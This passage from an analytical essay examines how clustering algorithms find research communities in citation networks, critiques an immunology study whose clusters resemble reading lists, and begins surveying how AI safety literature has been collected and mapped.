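One remedy is to cluster again inside each cluster. When the 2014 method did this on the ring of 24 groups, in all three runs the first round merged some groups and the second separated them correctly. Another remedy is to use CPM, which separates the two tight groups whenever γ is above 1/16, however large the network around them. Traag and others had proved in earlier work that CPM is "resolution-limit-free" in this sense. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) argues that their definition of the term is too weak. A method that returned the whole ring as one cluster would satisfy it without finding any of the groups.

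The researcher must also choose γ for CPM, and the choice greatly affects the clusters. When Park and colleagues tried five values from 0.5 to 0.0001 on Open Citations, the share of publications in clusters of at least 11 ranged from 6% to 99%. Someone who already knew the size of the groups could pick a suitable value, but a newcomer trying to discover the groups doesn't know their size.

### How well clusters hold together

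Park's team wanted to identify research communities in the scientific literature, and they tested whether clusters were even mildly well connected. A cluster of n papers passed if its minimum cut was greater than log₁₀ n. This requires a minimum cut of at least 2 for a cluster of 11 papers, 3 for 100 papers and 5 for 34,000. The tight group of four passes easily. The survey with seven references also passes, because its minimum cut of 1 is greater than log₁₀ 8, which is about 0.9. A survey with nine references would fail, because log₁₀ 10 is exactly 1.

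The team applied five methods to seven networks: four citation networks (including one of patents), a social network and two Wikipedia networks. The methods were Leiden with CPM, Leiden with modularity, Infomap, Markov clustering and iterative k-core clustering, which here required every member to have at least ten links inside its cluster. Every method produced some poorly connected clusters. On Open Citations, Leiden with modularity produced 2,184 clusters containing 99.4% of the publications, and 98.7% of those clusters could be split by removing one link.

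The 98.7% shows only that nearly every cluster had at least one loosely attached part, which might be half the cluster or a single paper. These clusters had about 34,000 publications on average, and a single paper with one link to the others reduces the whole cluster's minimum cut to 1. Cutting that link would detach one paper and leave the rest intact.

Other methods gave mixed results. For Infomap, the share of well-connected clusters ranged from 5% on the social network to 92.4% on the patents. Markov clustering finished only on the smallest network, which had 34,546 physics papers. There, 81.3% of its clusters were well connected and 7.2% were in separate pieces. Between 86% and 94% of the k-core clusters were well connected, but they covered only 23.6% of Open Citations.

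The team built a repair tool called the Connectivity Modifier to see what remained once the weak connections were gone. It removes papers with too few links to their cluster, splits the cluster at its minimum cut if that cut is too small, clusters the parts again, and repeats this until every cluster passes both tests. It also drops clusters that are trees or have ten or fewer papers. After repair, Leiden's clusters covered at most 68.7% of Open Citations and at most 24.6% of a second network, built from the literature on exosomes (small packets that cells release).

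Park and colleagues therefore doubt that all of a literature belongs to communities, and suggest that methods that assign every paper may be forcing weakly connected papers into clusters. To test this, they generated 34 artificial networks that resembled the real ones, except that every node belonged to a planted community. In many cases, the repair tool reduced coverage much more in the real networks than in the artificial ones, and it never reduced coverage more in the artificial ones. If the tool simply discarded too much, coverage should have fallen equally in both.

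This supports their doubt only weakly. Many of the planted communities were themselves in separate pieces, so the artificial networks were poor copies. *RECCS* (Anne, Vu-Le and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem when it used stochastic block models to imitate 110 real networks whose clusters were all well connected. In more than half of the imitations, at least 40% of the planted clusters were disconnected. *RECCS* also presents a generator that adds links to reconnect such clusters, which should make later tests fairer.

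The low coverage also depends on how a community is defined. Park's team acknowledge that their clusters may resemble only the cores of larger communities, and that the repair may remove informative weak links. Among Price and Beaver's biochemists, the repair might keep the papers by the nucleus of 30 and discard nearly everyone else's. It would also discard a young college that had written only ten papers.

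Later versions dropped the size limit. *Improved Community Detection using Stochastic Block Models* (2024) reports that repair had usually made Leiden's clusters more accurate on artificial networks, and that when it made them less accurate, the cause was the removal of small clusters. That study also used a simpler repair, which splits weak clusters at their minimum cut without clustering the parts again. *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection* (2025) applied the simpler repair to block-model clusters, with the same log₁₀ n threshold. *On the Optimization of Methods for Establishing Well-Connected Communities* (2025) sets out both procedures step by step. Researchers can now check a cluster's connections routinely, but the threshold is still a convention that nobody has derived from how research groups cite each other.

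### Different methods, different clusters

Šubelj, van Eck and Waltman (2016), in *Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations*, ran 30 methods on the same citation networks. Van Eck and Waltman then examined the results for their own specialty, scientometrics, which is the quantitative study of science. The network they used covered library and information science and had 32,628 publications. Some of the results were:

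| Method | Clusters | Links inside clusters | Van Eck and Waltman's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced propagation | 1,002 | 86% | Too coarse |
| Infomap | 1,871 | 62% | Best |
| OSLOM | 1,914 | 46% | Splits some topics and misplaces many papers |
| Graclus | 2,175 | 29% | Too fine |

Balanced propagation, which repeatedly gives each paper the label most common among its neighbours, put 3,808 publications in one cluster that covered almost all of scientometrics. Graclus requires the user to choose the number of clusters. Even when set to produce fewer, larger clusters, it spread the papers on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record, over four clusters. The experts could see a reason for only one of the four.

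For a single cluster, the share of links that stay inside it equals one minus its conductance. Balanced propagation kept the largest share of links inside clusters of any method in the table, but the experts found its clusters useless for identifying topics. They preferred Infomap, which left more than a third of all links running between clusters. Large clusters keep most links inside simply because they are large, so low conductance is a poor guide to whether a specialist will find a cluster meaningful.

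Van Eck and Waltman preferred Infomap even though they had developed one of the modularity methods in the comparison. But they were only two people judging one subfield, and Šubelj and colleagues warn that other experts might disagree. The two experts also found that in Infomap's clusters of fewer than 100 papers, about a quarter of the papers often had little to do with the main topic. An invisible college would probably produce a cluster of about that size.

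Running the same method twice can also produce different clusters. On a scale where 0 means identical results, two runs of Infomap differed by 0.13, two runs of Louvain by 0.19 and two runs of Graclus by 0.42. Anyone publishing a map that names people should at least show which clusters reappear in a second run.

*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared clustering methods without experts, by hiding some of a network's links and testing how well the clusters predicted them. The methods differed widely in the number and contents of the clusters they found, and none was best on every network. This test can identify methods that treat noise as structure, but it can't distinguish a research group from a popular topic, because both help to predict hidden links.

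### What the links bring together

The clusters depend on the type of link between publications as well as the algorithm. In *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, Klavans and Boyack clustered publications by direct citation, bibliographic coupling and co-citation. They assumed that an article with at least 100 references covers one topic, so better clusters should concentrate more of its references in a few clusters. Direct citation did best on this test.

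Nearly half of these long articles were reviews, so a method scores better on the test if it keeps a review's references together. This is how the reading list became a cluster. The test suits a taxonomy of subjects, because the references of a good review belong together there, but it may be the wrong test for finding groups of researchers.

The comparison also used 17 years of publications for direct citation, but only one year for coupling and three for co-citation. In an earlier study with a five-year window, the same researchers had ranked coupling first and direct citation a distant third, a result they attribute to the short window. Because so much of the AI safety literature is new, it is closer to the earlier case. Coupling may therefore suit it better than the later ranking suggests.

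Some subjects form clusters much more readily than others. In *Which topics are best represented by science maps*, Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024) used the Leiden algorithm to cluster 2.9 million biomedical papers by citations and, separately, by text similarity. For each of 10,191 subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers, they picked the clusters containing the most papers with that term, until the chosen clusters covered a set share of those papers. They then measured purity, the proportion of papers in the chosen clusters that had the term.

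With citation links, diseases ranked first and places ranked last in all 45 combinations of settings. Organisms also did well, while scientific disciplines did badly. Text similarity gave much the same order. Bascur and colleagues conclude that how scientists cite each other is only weakly related to how they define their fields. They point to a study by Held and Velden in which papers from invasion biology, the field that examines how species spread into new places, were scattered among clusters about particular species.

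A college could be scattered in the same way if its members share an approach to AI safety but apply it to different problems, and each paper mostly cites earlier work on its own problem. The algorithm would then group the papers by problem rather than by approach.

Which subjects emerge as clusters depends on how papers are linked. In *Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge*, Bascur, Costas and Verberne (2024) linked papers by shared authors. Topics about places, which citation and text had recovered worst, formed much purer clusters than they did with text similarity, but most other topics did worse. The team suggests that authors tend to keep studying the same regions. Shared authorship evidently reflects something about researchers' careers that citations miss, although a person may write about one country for 20 years without belonging to any group.

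Authors also cite for different reasons in different parts of a paper, often to place their work in a wider literature in the introduction and to credit a technique or tool in the methods section. In 2026, Bascur and Verberne reported in *Science maps created exclusively with section-specific citations* that using citations from only one section at a time made clusters worse for almost all of 122 subject categories. Introductions did best, with most topics improving in only two categories, and methods sections did worst. But the methods network had only 16% as many citations as the full network it was compared with, while the introduction network had 55%, and the researchers think this explains most of the difference. They tested the clusters against subjects, so citations to a colleague's unpublished code or little-known technique may still be a better sign of contact than citations in an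 introduction.

### Papers that belong in two places

Most of these methods put each paper in exactly one cluster, which is often wrong. A paper on lung cancer, for example, is about both lungs and cancer. *Identifying Overlapping and Hierarchical Thematic Structures in Networks of Scholarly Papers* (Havemann, Gläser and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1977 study of particle physics in which half of a specialty's references were to articles outside it. Earlier researchers had found no natural boundaries between clusters of papers and had drawn their own to suit their purpose. Havemann's team suggest that overlaps may be hiding the natural boundaries.

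Three ways of allowing overlap have been tested on 492 information-science papers. One starts from ordinary clusters and lets a paper near a border belong partly to both sides. Another grows a separate cluster around each paper, adding neighbours while they improve the fit, and lets these clusters overlap. The third clusters the citation links instead of the papers. A reference usually has one purpose even when the paper has several, so each reference can go in a single cluster. If 4 of a paper's 16 references fall in one cluster and 12 in another, the paper belongs one quarter to the first and three quarters to the second.

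Allowing partial membership in several clusters suits invisible colleges better than a strict division does, since a researcher can belong to two colleges, and Crane thought new ideas came in through members with ties to other fields. But it produces degrees of membership instead of a list of members. Someone then has to decide whether to list a researcher whose papers belong one quarter to a cluster, which can't be determined from the citations.

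## The immunology study and what its reviewers validated

Citations can't settle which papers belong together, but a specialist can read the papers and judge. Chandrasekharan and colleagues gave two reviewers 100 of the clusters that a program found in the immunology literature, and the reviewers thought 77 of them had one clear theme. The team took this as a sign that the people who wrote the papers in such a cluster may form a community. Whether the result supports that inference depends on what the reviewers judged and how the clusters were built.

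### From two million articles to 35 clusters

The team began with immunology papers from 1985 to 1995 in Scopus, a citation database, and added articles connected to them by citation, producing a network of 2.16 million articles. Markov clustering divided the network into 134,094 clusters averaging about 16 articles each. The team concentrated on the 16,909 clusters with 30 to 350 articles.

They then looked for clusters that a second algorithm would also find. In the 2020 preprint this was Graclus, one of the methods that Šubelj and colleagues had compared. For each cluster from the whole network, the team found a matching Markov cluster and a matching Graclus cluster in the data for a single year. They measured the overlap between these two as the number of papers in both divided by the number in either. For example, a Markov cluster of 190 papers and a Graclus cluster of 194 shared about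 188, so their overlap was

188 / (190 + 194 − 188) = 0.96.

About a fifth of the 16,909 clusters (3,669) had an overlap above 0.9.

The reviewers read titles and abstracts and rated 100 Markov clusters on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave 77 clusters the top rating, for one clear theme. Another 18 had a moderate theme and 5 a poor one, and none received the lowest rating. Thirty-five of the 77 also had an overlap above 0.9, and the team studied the people who wrote the papers in those clusters.

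### A judgement about subject matter

The reviewers rated thematic relatedness, meaning whether the papers in a cluster share a subject. Both had co-authored the study. Each cluster had only one reviewer, so we can't tell how often the two would have disagreed, or whether some of the 18 moderate ratings came from a stricter reviewer. The team acknowledged this limitation and the small sample, and called it "premature to draw definitive conclusions" even about the themes.

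Most of the ratings are probably still right. A biologist can usually tell from 100 titles whether they concern one disease or several. But a shared problem is only one of the five criteria for an invisible college. Titles and abstracts don't show whether the authors knew of each other or exchanged drafts. The authors' addresses could have shown whether they worked at several institutions, but the review did not cover this.

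The invented field with 100 topics shows how little such a rating may add. It had 10 dense clusters that belonged to colleges and 45 that belonged only to topics. Suppose that reviewers give the top rating to 90% of the college clusters and 75% of the topic clusters. The chance that a top-rated cluster belongs to a college is then

9 / (9 + 33.75) = 0.21,

compared with 0.18 before the review. To raise this figure much, reviewers would have to judge something that colleges have and busy topics lack.

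Chandrasekharan and colleagues raised a similar objection to another measure, coherence, which compares the wording of titles and abstracts. They gave coherence little weight because papers can examine similar questions without their authors being aware of each other. A reviewer can also find two papers related when their authors are unaware of each other. Measures based on citations, such as conductance, avoid only part of this problem, although the team thought they avoided it. A citation suggests that the citing author knew of the cited paper, but not that the cited author had heard of the citing author.

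### Clusters shaped like a reading list

The preprint lists the number of papers and links in each of the 35 clusters. Four of them are:

| Papers in Markov cluster | Links inside it | Papers in Graclus match | Links inside the match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 189 | 194 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 328 | 327 | 327 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 114 | 113 | 112 | 111 | 0.98 |
| 106 | 175 | 106 | 175 | 1.00 |

In 33 of the 35 cases, the Markov cluster has exactly one fewer link than it has papers. This comes from reading the table and is not one of the study's stated findings. A connected cluster can't have fewer links, because each additional paper needs at least one link to join. A connected cluster with exactly that many is a tree, so there is only one route between any two papers, and removing any link splits the cluster. All 33 would therefore fail the test that Park and colleagues later proposed.

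A tree also contains no triangles, in which three papers all link to each other. Researchers who build on each other's work often produce triangles, for example when someone cites both a colleague's paper and the older paper it extended. The 33 clusters contain more than 5,000 papers but, if each cluster is connected, no triangles. The literature may contain triangles that the network lacks, because a network built from papers published since 1985 may omit many citations between older works. The algorithm could not have used any missing citations when it formed the clusters.

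A tree can be a reading list, but it can also be a chain in which each paper cites the previous one, which might record a research group's progress over several years. The Graclus results rule out long chains in most of these cases. In 25 of the 35 pairs, the Graclus cluster had no internal links because, as the team found, it lacked the most highly connected papers. For the 328-paper cluster in the table, the sizes and overlap imply that the Graclus match contained all but two of its papers. Those 326 papers had no links to each other, so all 327 links must involve at least one of the other two. By the same calculation, every link in each of the 25 Markov clusters involves at least one of a small set of papers, numbering between two and eight. Many of these clusters are probably one paper with its references, or one paper with the later papers that cite it, plus a few others.

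The overlap of 0.99 between the two algorithms is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Graclus had grouped hundreds of papers with no links between them, which gives a conductance of 1, the worst possible value. The matching by year may also have favoured reading lists. In two cases that the team describes in detail, clusters of 325 and 111 papers from the whole network had Markov matches of 328 and 114 papers in a single year's data. A survey and its references could easily pass such a test, because all the links between them appear when the survey does, but a group that published steadily for a decade probably could not.

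The team noticed clusters of this kind and called them "edge cases". One had 125 papers on NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One of those papers, from 1987, cited 123 of the others, and the last paper cited it. In another cluster, 107 papers all cited a 1992 comparison of two blood vessel diseases. Another consisted of a single article on a bacterial toxin, with 351 links from other clusters. For contrast, the team described a cluster of 185 papers in which 88 cited others in the cluster and 102 were cited by others in it.

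Chandrasekharan and colleagues considered edge cases uncommon, but wrote that analysts should find them and either remove them or combine them with other clusters. Edge cases may be uncommon among all 134,094 clusters, but the table suggests that they make up most of the 35 the team selected. The last step of the preprint's recommended procedure is to remove clusters in which only one author cites the others, or only one author receives citations. If the team had applied this filter to the 35, few might have remained.

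Reading lists also offer a simple explanation for the reviewers' high ratings. A specialist who writes a survey of painkillers chooses references about painkillers, so a reviewer who later reads the titles will find a clear theme.

### Hundreds of authors

The 35 clusters had between 199 and 1,628 authors each, so even the smallest had about twice as many people as Price thought could communicate easily. In each cluster, between 70% and 91% of the authors had only one paper. A few had many more papers, and the team compared this pattern with the one in Price and Beaver's mailing list of biochemists.

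The resemblance is weak evidence of a community. In most large collections of papers, many authors appear once and a few appear often, and this is probably true of a survey's references too. Price and Beaver had the list's membership as evidence, as well as the counts. In the immunology clusters, citation among the most productive 5% of authors ranged from 0 to 100%, so in at least one cluster the people who looked most like a nucleus did not cite each other.

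The clusters are also hard to interpret as communities when we count how many each author appears in. The network's 2.8 million authors contributed to an average of 3.1 clusters each, which is a plausible number of research interests. But about 2,300 people had papers in 100 or more clusters, and one had 1,005 papers spread over 623, which is more research communities than anyone belongs to. Those 1,005 papers had received only 193 citations, so appearing in many clusters isn't a sign of influence either. The team recommended comparing the citations that authors receive with those they make, to separate influential authors from people who mainly cite influential work.

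The reviewers worked for the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). On its research news page, AIBS (2020) wrote that expert review of the clusters' thematic relatedness had "validated" the method, and suggested using it to identify expertise or conflicts of interest in peer review. A cluster with a clear theme could well help an editor find expertise. Someone who needs a reviewer for a paper on painkillers could start with the authors in the NSAID cluster. But as a check for conflicts of interest, the same cluster would connect everyone who wrote its 123 papers, and they may have nothing in common except that one article cited them all.

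### What changed in the journal version

The version in the journal *Quantitative Science Studies* used a different second algorithm. *Center-Periphery Structure in Communities* (Wedell, Park and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that the journal version combined Markov clustering with Leiden and covered ecology as well as immunology. Leiden guarantees that its clusters are connected, but a tree-shaped cluster is also connected, so this change alone would not exclude reading lists.

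The journal version was also more cautious. In the preprint, Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that their author communities were "likely communities of practice", but in the journal's abstract they wrote only that these "may represent" valid ones. They warned that popular measures of cluster quality need careful interpretation in a search for author communities, and suggested that context-specific criteria have a role. For example, the clusters in the table of trees had low conductance, but this can happen just because hardly anyone else in that year's data cited the same papers.

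The preprint also warned against assuming the same trends in other fields, and cited Wallace and colleagues on how much citation habits vary between fields. AI safety probably differs from immunology at least that much, because a forum post may come before a paper or replace it.

### Clusters with a core

Wedell and colleagues looked for clusters with a core and a periphery, like those Price and Beaver had described. They wanted to avoid clusters made of one article and its many references, or of one heavily cited article and the papers that cite it. Each core paper must be linked to at least k other core papers, with k set at 5 or 10. The core must also be connected and have more internal links than chance would predict. A peripheral paper must be linked to at least two core papers. A survey's references fail this test if each one is linked only to the survey.

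To find the cores, the program deletes every paper with fewer than a given number of links, and repeats this until every remaining paper has at least that many links to the others. It finds the highest number for which any papers remain, saves those papers as a cluster if they pass the chance test, removes them from the network and starts again. It stops when the highest number falls below k. Later stages can split large cores with Graclus and attach peripheral papers.

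The team tested this on the literature about exosomes. They started with 11,156 articles, added every paper that cited or was cited by one of them, and then repeated this step for the enlarged set. The resulting network had 14.7 million publications and nearly 100 million links, so a two-step citation search evidently reaches far beyond the researchers it started with. One article in the network, which describes a way of measuring protein, had 256,836 links.

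The team used 1,218 papers cited by 12 recent reviews as markers to find the clusters relevant to exosomes. Ten of these reviews appeared in one journal, *FASEB BioAdvances*, in 2021, so the markers may reflect the interests of one circle of authors and editors. The markers can show that a cluster is about the right subject, much as the immunology reviewers did, but not that its authors were in contact.

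Fewer than 1% of the 488,285 clusters that Leiden produced at its lowest resolution had the required structure. With all its stages, the new program put between 19% and 28% of the publications into qualifying clusters. In some versions, though, its largest cluster had more than 500,000 papers, and the team admitted that they did not know what anyone could learn from clusters of tens of thousands.

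They used 12 versions of the clustering to choose two small clusters for a closer look. One dense cluster contained 256 markers, but only 8 of these stayed together in all 12 versions. Another contained 227, of which only 4 stayed together. For each of these two sets, the team selected the smallest cluster that contained it:

| | Cancer cluster | Nervous system cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 73 | 145 |
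| Core papers | 47 | 129 |
| Authors | 356 | 742 |
| Authors with only one paper in the cluster | 301 | 650 |
| Most papers by one author | 17 | 7 |
| Separate co-author groups | 4 | 17 |
| Authors in these co-author groups | 52 | 85 |

The co-author groups link people who wrote at least two of the cluster's papers together. In the cancer cluster, the groups had 5, 8, 11 and 28 members. In the nervous system cluster, the largest had 18 and the others had 7 or fewer.

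This looks much more like an invisible college than the immunology trees do. A college spread over several institutions might well consist of separate teams working on one problem and citing each other's papers, but four rival laboratories that never spoke could produce the same cluster. The two clusters also shared 14 authors, who may have passed ideas between them as Crane's model predicts, but the study used only citations, so it has no evidence of what they told anyone.

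Wedell and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by defining collaboration to include building on other researchers' discoveries. They treat a citation as a sign of such collaboration. Under this definition, researchers in a dense cluster collaborate even if they have never met, so premise 3 becomes true without any evidence of contact. The team recognised that citations were not enough and recommended adding information about institutions, conference presentations and funding. They also thought two clusters too few to support general conclusions and warned that their method favours well-cited and well-funded authors.

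### Starting from the researchers

Velden and Lagoze began their study, *The Extraction of Community Structures from Publication Networks* (2013), with fieldwork. One of them spent several weeks with each of five research groups, observing their work and interviewing most of their members. The groups came from two specialties, one in synthetic chemistry and one on the border between chemistry and physics. They then collected 20 years of publications from both specialties, 14,599 in synthetic chemistry and 65,003 in the other.

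They used Infomap to cluster the co-authors and compared the results with what they had learned on their visits. The clusters were "very plausible" matches for the groups that produced most of the original work. One contained a large experimental physics group, with 82 co-authors over the 20 years, and another a theoretical group of 16. Infomap also merged two chemistry groups whose leaders were friends and had worked closely together for years. This would be a mistake if the aim were to recover a list of laboratories, but someone looking for an invisible college wants to find ties like that friendship.

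Senior researchers also helped the team interpret pictures of the networks. Two clusters might be linked because their members collaborated regularly, or only because someone had changed jobs or one laboratory had done another a single favour. The team kept only the links that suggested regular collaboration. In the main connected part of each co-author network, only 9% of the clusters in synthetic chemistry and 23% in the other specialty still had a link to another cluster. Counting all co-authorship equally would have shown many more ties between groups.

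The visits improved the corpus too. One participant had suggested a search term that brought in research on larger particles. In the network, few authors worked on both these particles and the specialty's main subjects. The team knew from the interviews that the larger particles required different skills, so they dropped the term.

When the team clustered papers by citation instead of clustering authors, the clusters mostly followed subjects and disciplines. Some of the distances between these clusters matched what researchers said. For example, members of an experimental physics group, who prized objects in which "every atom counts", had reservations about the "dirty chemistry" of a physical chemistry group. But the two groups were collaborating at the time, so the distance between their clusters did not reflect a lack of contact.

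This is much better evidence about people than a review of titles, but the visits covered only five groups, while the two specialties had 5,402 co-author clusters. The visits showed that algorithms could recover some known groups, but not what share of all the clusters were real groups. The clusters also corresponded to laboratories and close collaborations, and most invisible colleges would include several of these. Velden and Lagoze note that researchers rarely combine fieldwork with network analysis. One of the few exceptions they list is Zuccala's 2004 study of invisible colleges in mathematics, which extended the earlier work of Crane and Lievrouw.

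Velden later worked with Matthias Held on invasion biology, the specialty whose papers were scattered among clusters about particular species. A conference paper from this project, *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?* (2019), compared clusters made from the specialty's own publications with the places where the same publications fell on a map of all science. Both maps put almost a quarter of the papers into a topic about invasive plants, although the papers were spread very widely over the global map. A journal article followed, by Held and Velden (2022), *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of scientific fields?*

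The conference paper described a plan to interview invasion biologists and observe them at work, to learn how the clusters related to their "lived experience". The plant topic is a good case for this because it covers a quarter of the specialty and could be one community, several that seldom meet, or many people who happen to study plants. All three would probably look much the same on both maps.

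## Maps of AI safety topics from citations and text

The immunology study could start from the immunology papers in Scopus, but no leading research database has a category for AI safety, so anyone who maps the field must first decide which papers belong to it. Researchers' collections range from 383 papers to roughly 56,000, and how they chose the papers affects what their maps show.

### Choosing the papers

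The simplest rule is to search for a phrase. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI", and analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. A search like this finds people who use the phrase. The most prolific author was Roman Yampolskiy, with 25 publications. The University of Louisville, where he works, also had 25, tying with Oxford for the most of any institution. The 20 most cited publications include a review of battery monitoring for aircraft, but not *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper has the search phrase in its title, so Scopus probably doesn't index it.

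For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote 13 searches, one for AI safety in general and 12 for particular topics. They adjusted the wording until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They could not reach that level for verifiability, so they left it out. Because they chose the topics before seeing the papers, they could measure how fast each topic grew but could not discover new ones.

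The wording of a search can also change which topic a paper is counted under. Juric and colleagues counted papers that mention "existential risk" and "AI" as AI ethics, although Roytburg and Miller trace the safety tradition to people who worried about that risk. Juric and colleagues also required the word "ethics" in their search for value alignment, so the search would miss a technical paper that never used the word. Sampling the results shows how many irrelevant papers a search returns, but not how many relevant ones it misses.

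Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for AI terms together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and narrowed the results to 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the candidates, they kept 383, rejecting those that gave no safety motivation or applied only to one narrow domain. Following citations can find a paper that uses none of the search terms, but only if a chain of citations connects it to the starting papers. Researchers also have to decide when to stop following citations, or the collection may grow as unwieldy as the exosome network.

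The search terms probably affected their map of the field too. They linked words that occur in the same titles or abstracts, and the words fell into four clusters: AI's effects on people and society, the safe control of agents that learn by trial and error, classification, and adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to fool a model. In statistics, a robust method copes with bad data, so a search for "robust" and "machine learning" will find many papers on classifying noisy data. This may partly explain why noise and outliers came first among the risks in their review. They did check that every paper had a safety motivation, but a search without "robust" might have given less support to their view that AI safety continues older engineering.

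Lists compiled by hand avoid odd matches but depend on which work the compilers know. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) started with an existing bibliography and added papers from two others, a newsletter and their own reading. Arb Research also built its list by hand, and acknowledges in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that its team "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about.

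Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the corpus for their 2026 map partly from a list of laboratories. If clusters in this corpus matched the laboratories, the list would be part of the reason. They took their AI ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and treated everything presented there as ethics. One of those papers, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), is also among the most cited works on AI safety in the collection by Azmi and colleagues.

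The largest collection comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET staff read articles and marked the ones about AI safety, and ETO built a classifier to imitate their judgements. *How we define AI safety* calls ETO's definition "broad by design". The definition includes explainability, bias and the testing of AI systems in use. It usually leaves out research agendas and studies of the field, so it would probably exclude most of the five papers in the small network described earlier.

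The latest edition of ETO's almanac covers 2019 to 2024. It has about 56,000 AI safety articles, a total implied by ETO's *AI safety* page, which credits 11,829 articles, or 21%, to authors at American organisations. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the previous edition had about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes picks the wrong articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the almanac also leaves out research without an English title or abstract and anything that organisations keep private.

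The almanac's ten most prolific companies include IBM, Tencent and the car-parts maker Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is plausible for a count of all research on making AI work reliably, but it makes the ranking less useful for finding the people Arb Research writes about.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, selected whole clusters of papers linked by citations rather than individual papers. This can include relevant papers that use unexpected words, but also irrelevant papers in the same cluster.

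Five of these collections have five different largest topics:

| Collection | How the team chose papers | Papers | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | Two search phrases | 608 | Reinforcement learning |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Broad search and 11 starting papers | 383 | Noise and outliers |
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters | 15,197 | Adversarial examples |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Bibliographies and a forum | 2,845 | Foundations of alignment |
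| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Language model reading conference abstracts | 2,328 | Interpretability |

The table's entry for Azmi and colleagues is the most common keyword after "AI safety" and "artificial intelligence". The teams also stopped collecting papers at different dates, and some used broader categories than others, which must explain some of the variation. Even so, newcomers who saw only one of these maps would get a very different idea of the field depending on which one it was.

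### Eight clusters from a map of science

CSET built its Map of Science by sorting a huge collection of publications, drawn from several databases and arXiv, into clusters by citation. Toner and Acharya searched this existing map for three kinds of safety research. Robustness research is about keeping AI systems from failing in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and interpretability research is about explaining how models work. In reward learning, a system learns what people want instead of following a goal someone has written down.

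Toner and Acharya began with a list of keywords and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Some of these clusters had nothing to do with safety. One was about spelling correction, probably because "error correction" was on the list. They left "distributional shift", where a model is used on data unlike its training data, off the list because researchers use the term throughout machine learning.

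They next read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, which reduced the list to 13. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight remained:

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
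| Robustness | Attacks on models, including corrupted training data | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Understanding models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Learning goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
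| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model fail. In one case, small stickers on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign. The cluster on this subject contains 29% of the papers in the table and is the purest. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have drawn researchers away from related problems.

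The last two rows have two estimates each because the main text and the appendix give different figures. The sampling error is about 10 percentage points, so it can't easily explain the gap between 81% and 56%. Toner and Acharya were unsure whether to count research in which a robot copies a demonstration, and changing their minds about it could have reclassified many papers. Both estimates are above the 40% threshold, but they would lead to quite different totals for anyone using the clusters to count reward-learning papers.

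Toner and Acharya's method could miss relevant papers. A paper on reward learning might be in a large cluster about reinforcement learning in general, where too few papers used the keywords for the cluster to qualify. The clusters also mix people with different aims. Toner and Acharya knew of researchers who studied reward learning because they worried about giving AI systems the wrong goals, but much of the work in these clusters aimed at things like making robots more responsive to their users. Citation clustering groups these researchers together because they use the same techniques.

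The most surprising omission was a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. It contained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, along with philosophy and futurism. An estimated 41% of its papers were relevant, enough to pass the last test, but it failed an earlier test because fewer than half counted as AI papers. Toner and Acharya noticed the cluster and described it in an appendix. Someone who applied the rules without knowing the field could have missed this cluster, where researchers discussed AI safety as a subject in its own right.

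These clusters are also far too large to be invisible colleges. The Map of Science had nearly 2,000 clusters in which most papers were about AI, and these contained 1.9 million papers, or about 950 each. Wedell and colleagues examined two exosome clusters, the larger of which had 742 authors. Even the smallest cluster in the table has three times as many papers as that one. One of the eight clusters in the table might contain a college, but finding it would take another round of clustering.

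Before the study appeared, CSET updated its map, and none of the eight clusters survived in its original form. Each had a fairly similar replacement, so the subjects were reasonably stable. But a list of authors taken from one of these clusters would have changed, even if no research group had gained or lost a member. The themes also changed when ETO searched a later version of the map using its broader idea of safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* highlighted clusters on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, data poisoning and explainable machine learning.

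### Five clusters of alignment research

Kirchner and colleagues mapped alignment research to help newcomers find their way around it, and they included writing that citation databases usually miss. They collected many kinds of text, but their map used 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, so about three-quarters of it came from the forum. The data go up to March 2022, so the map leaves out most of the current literature.

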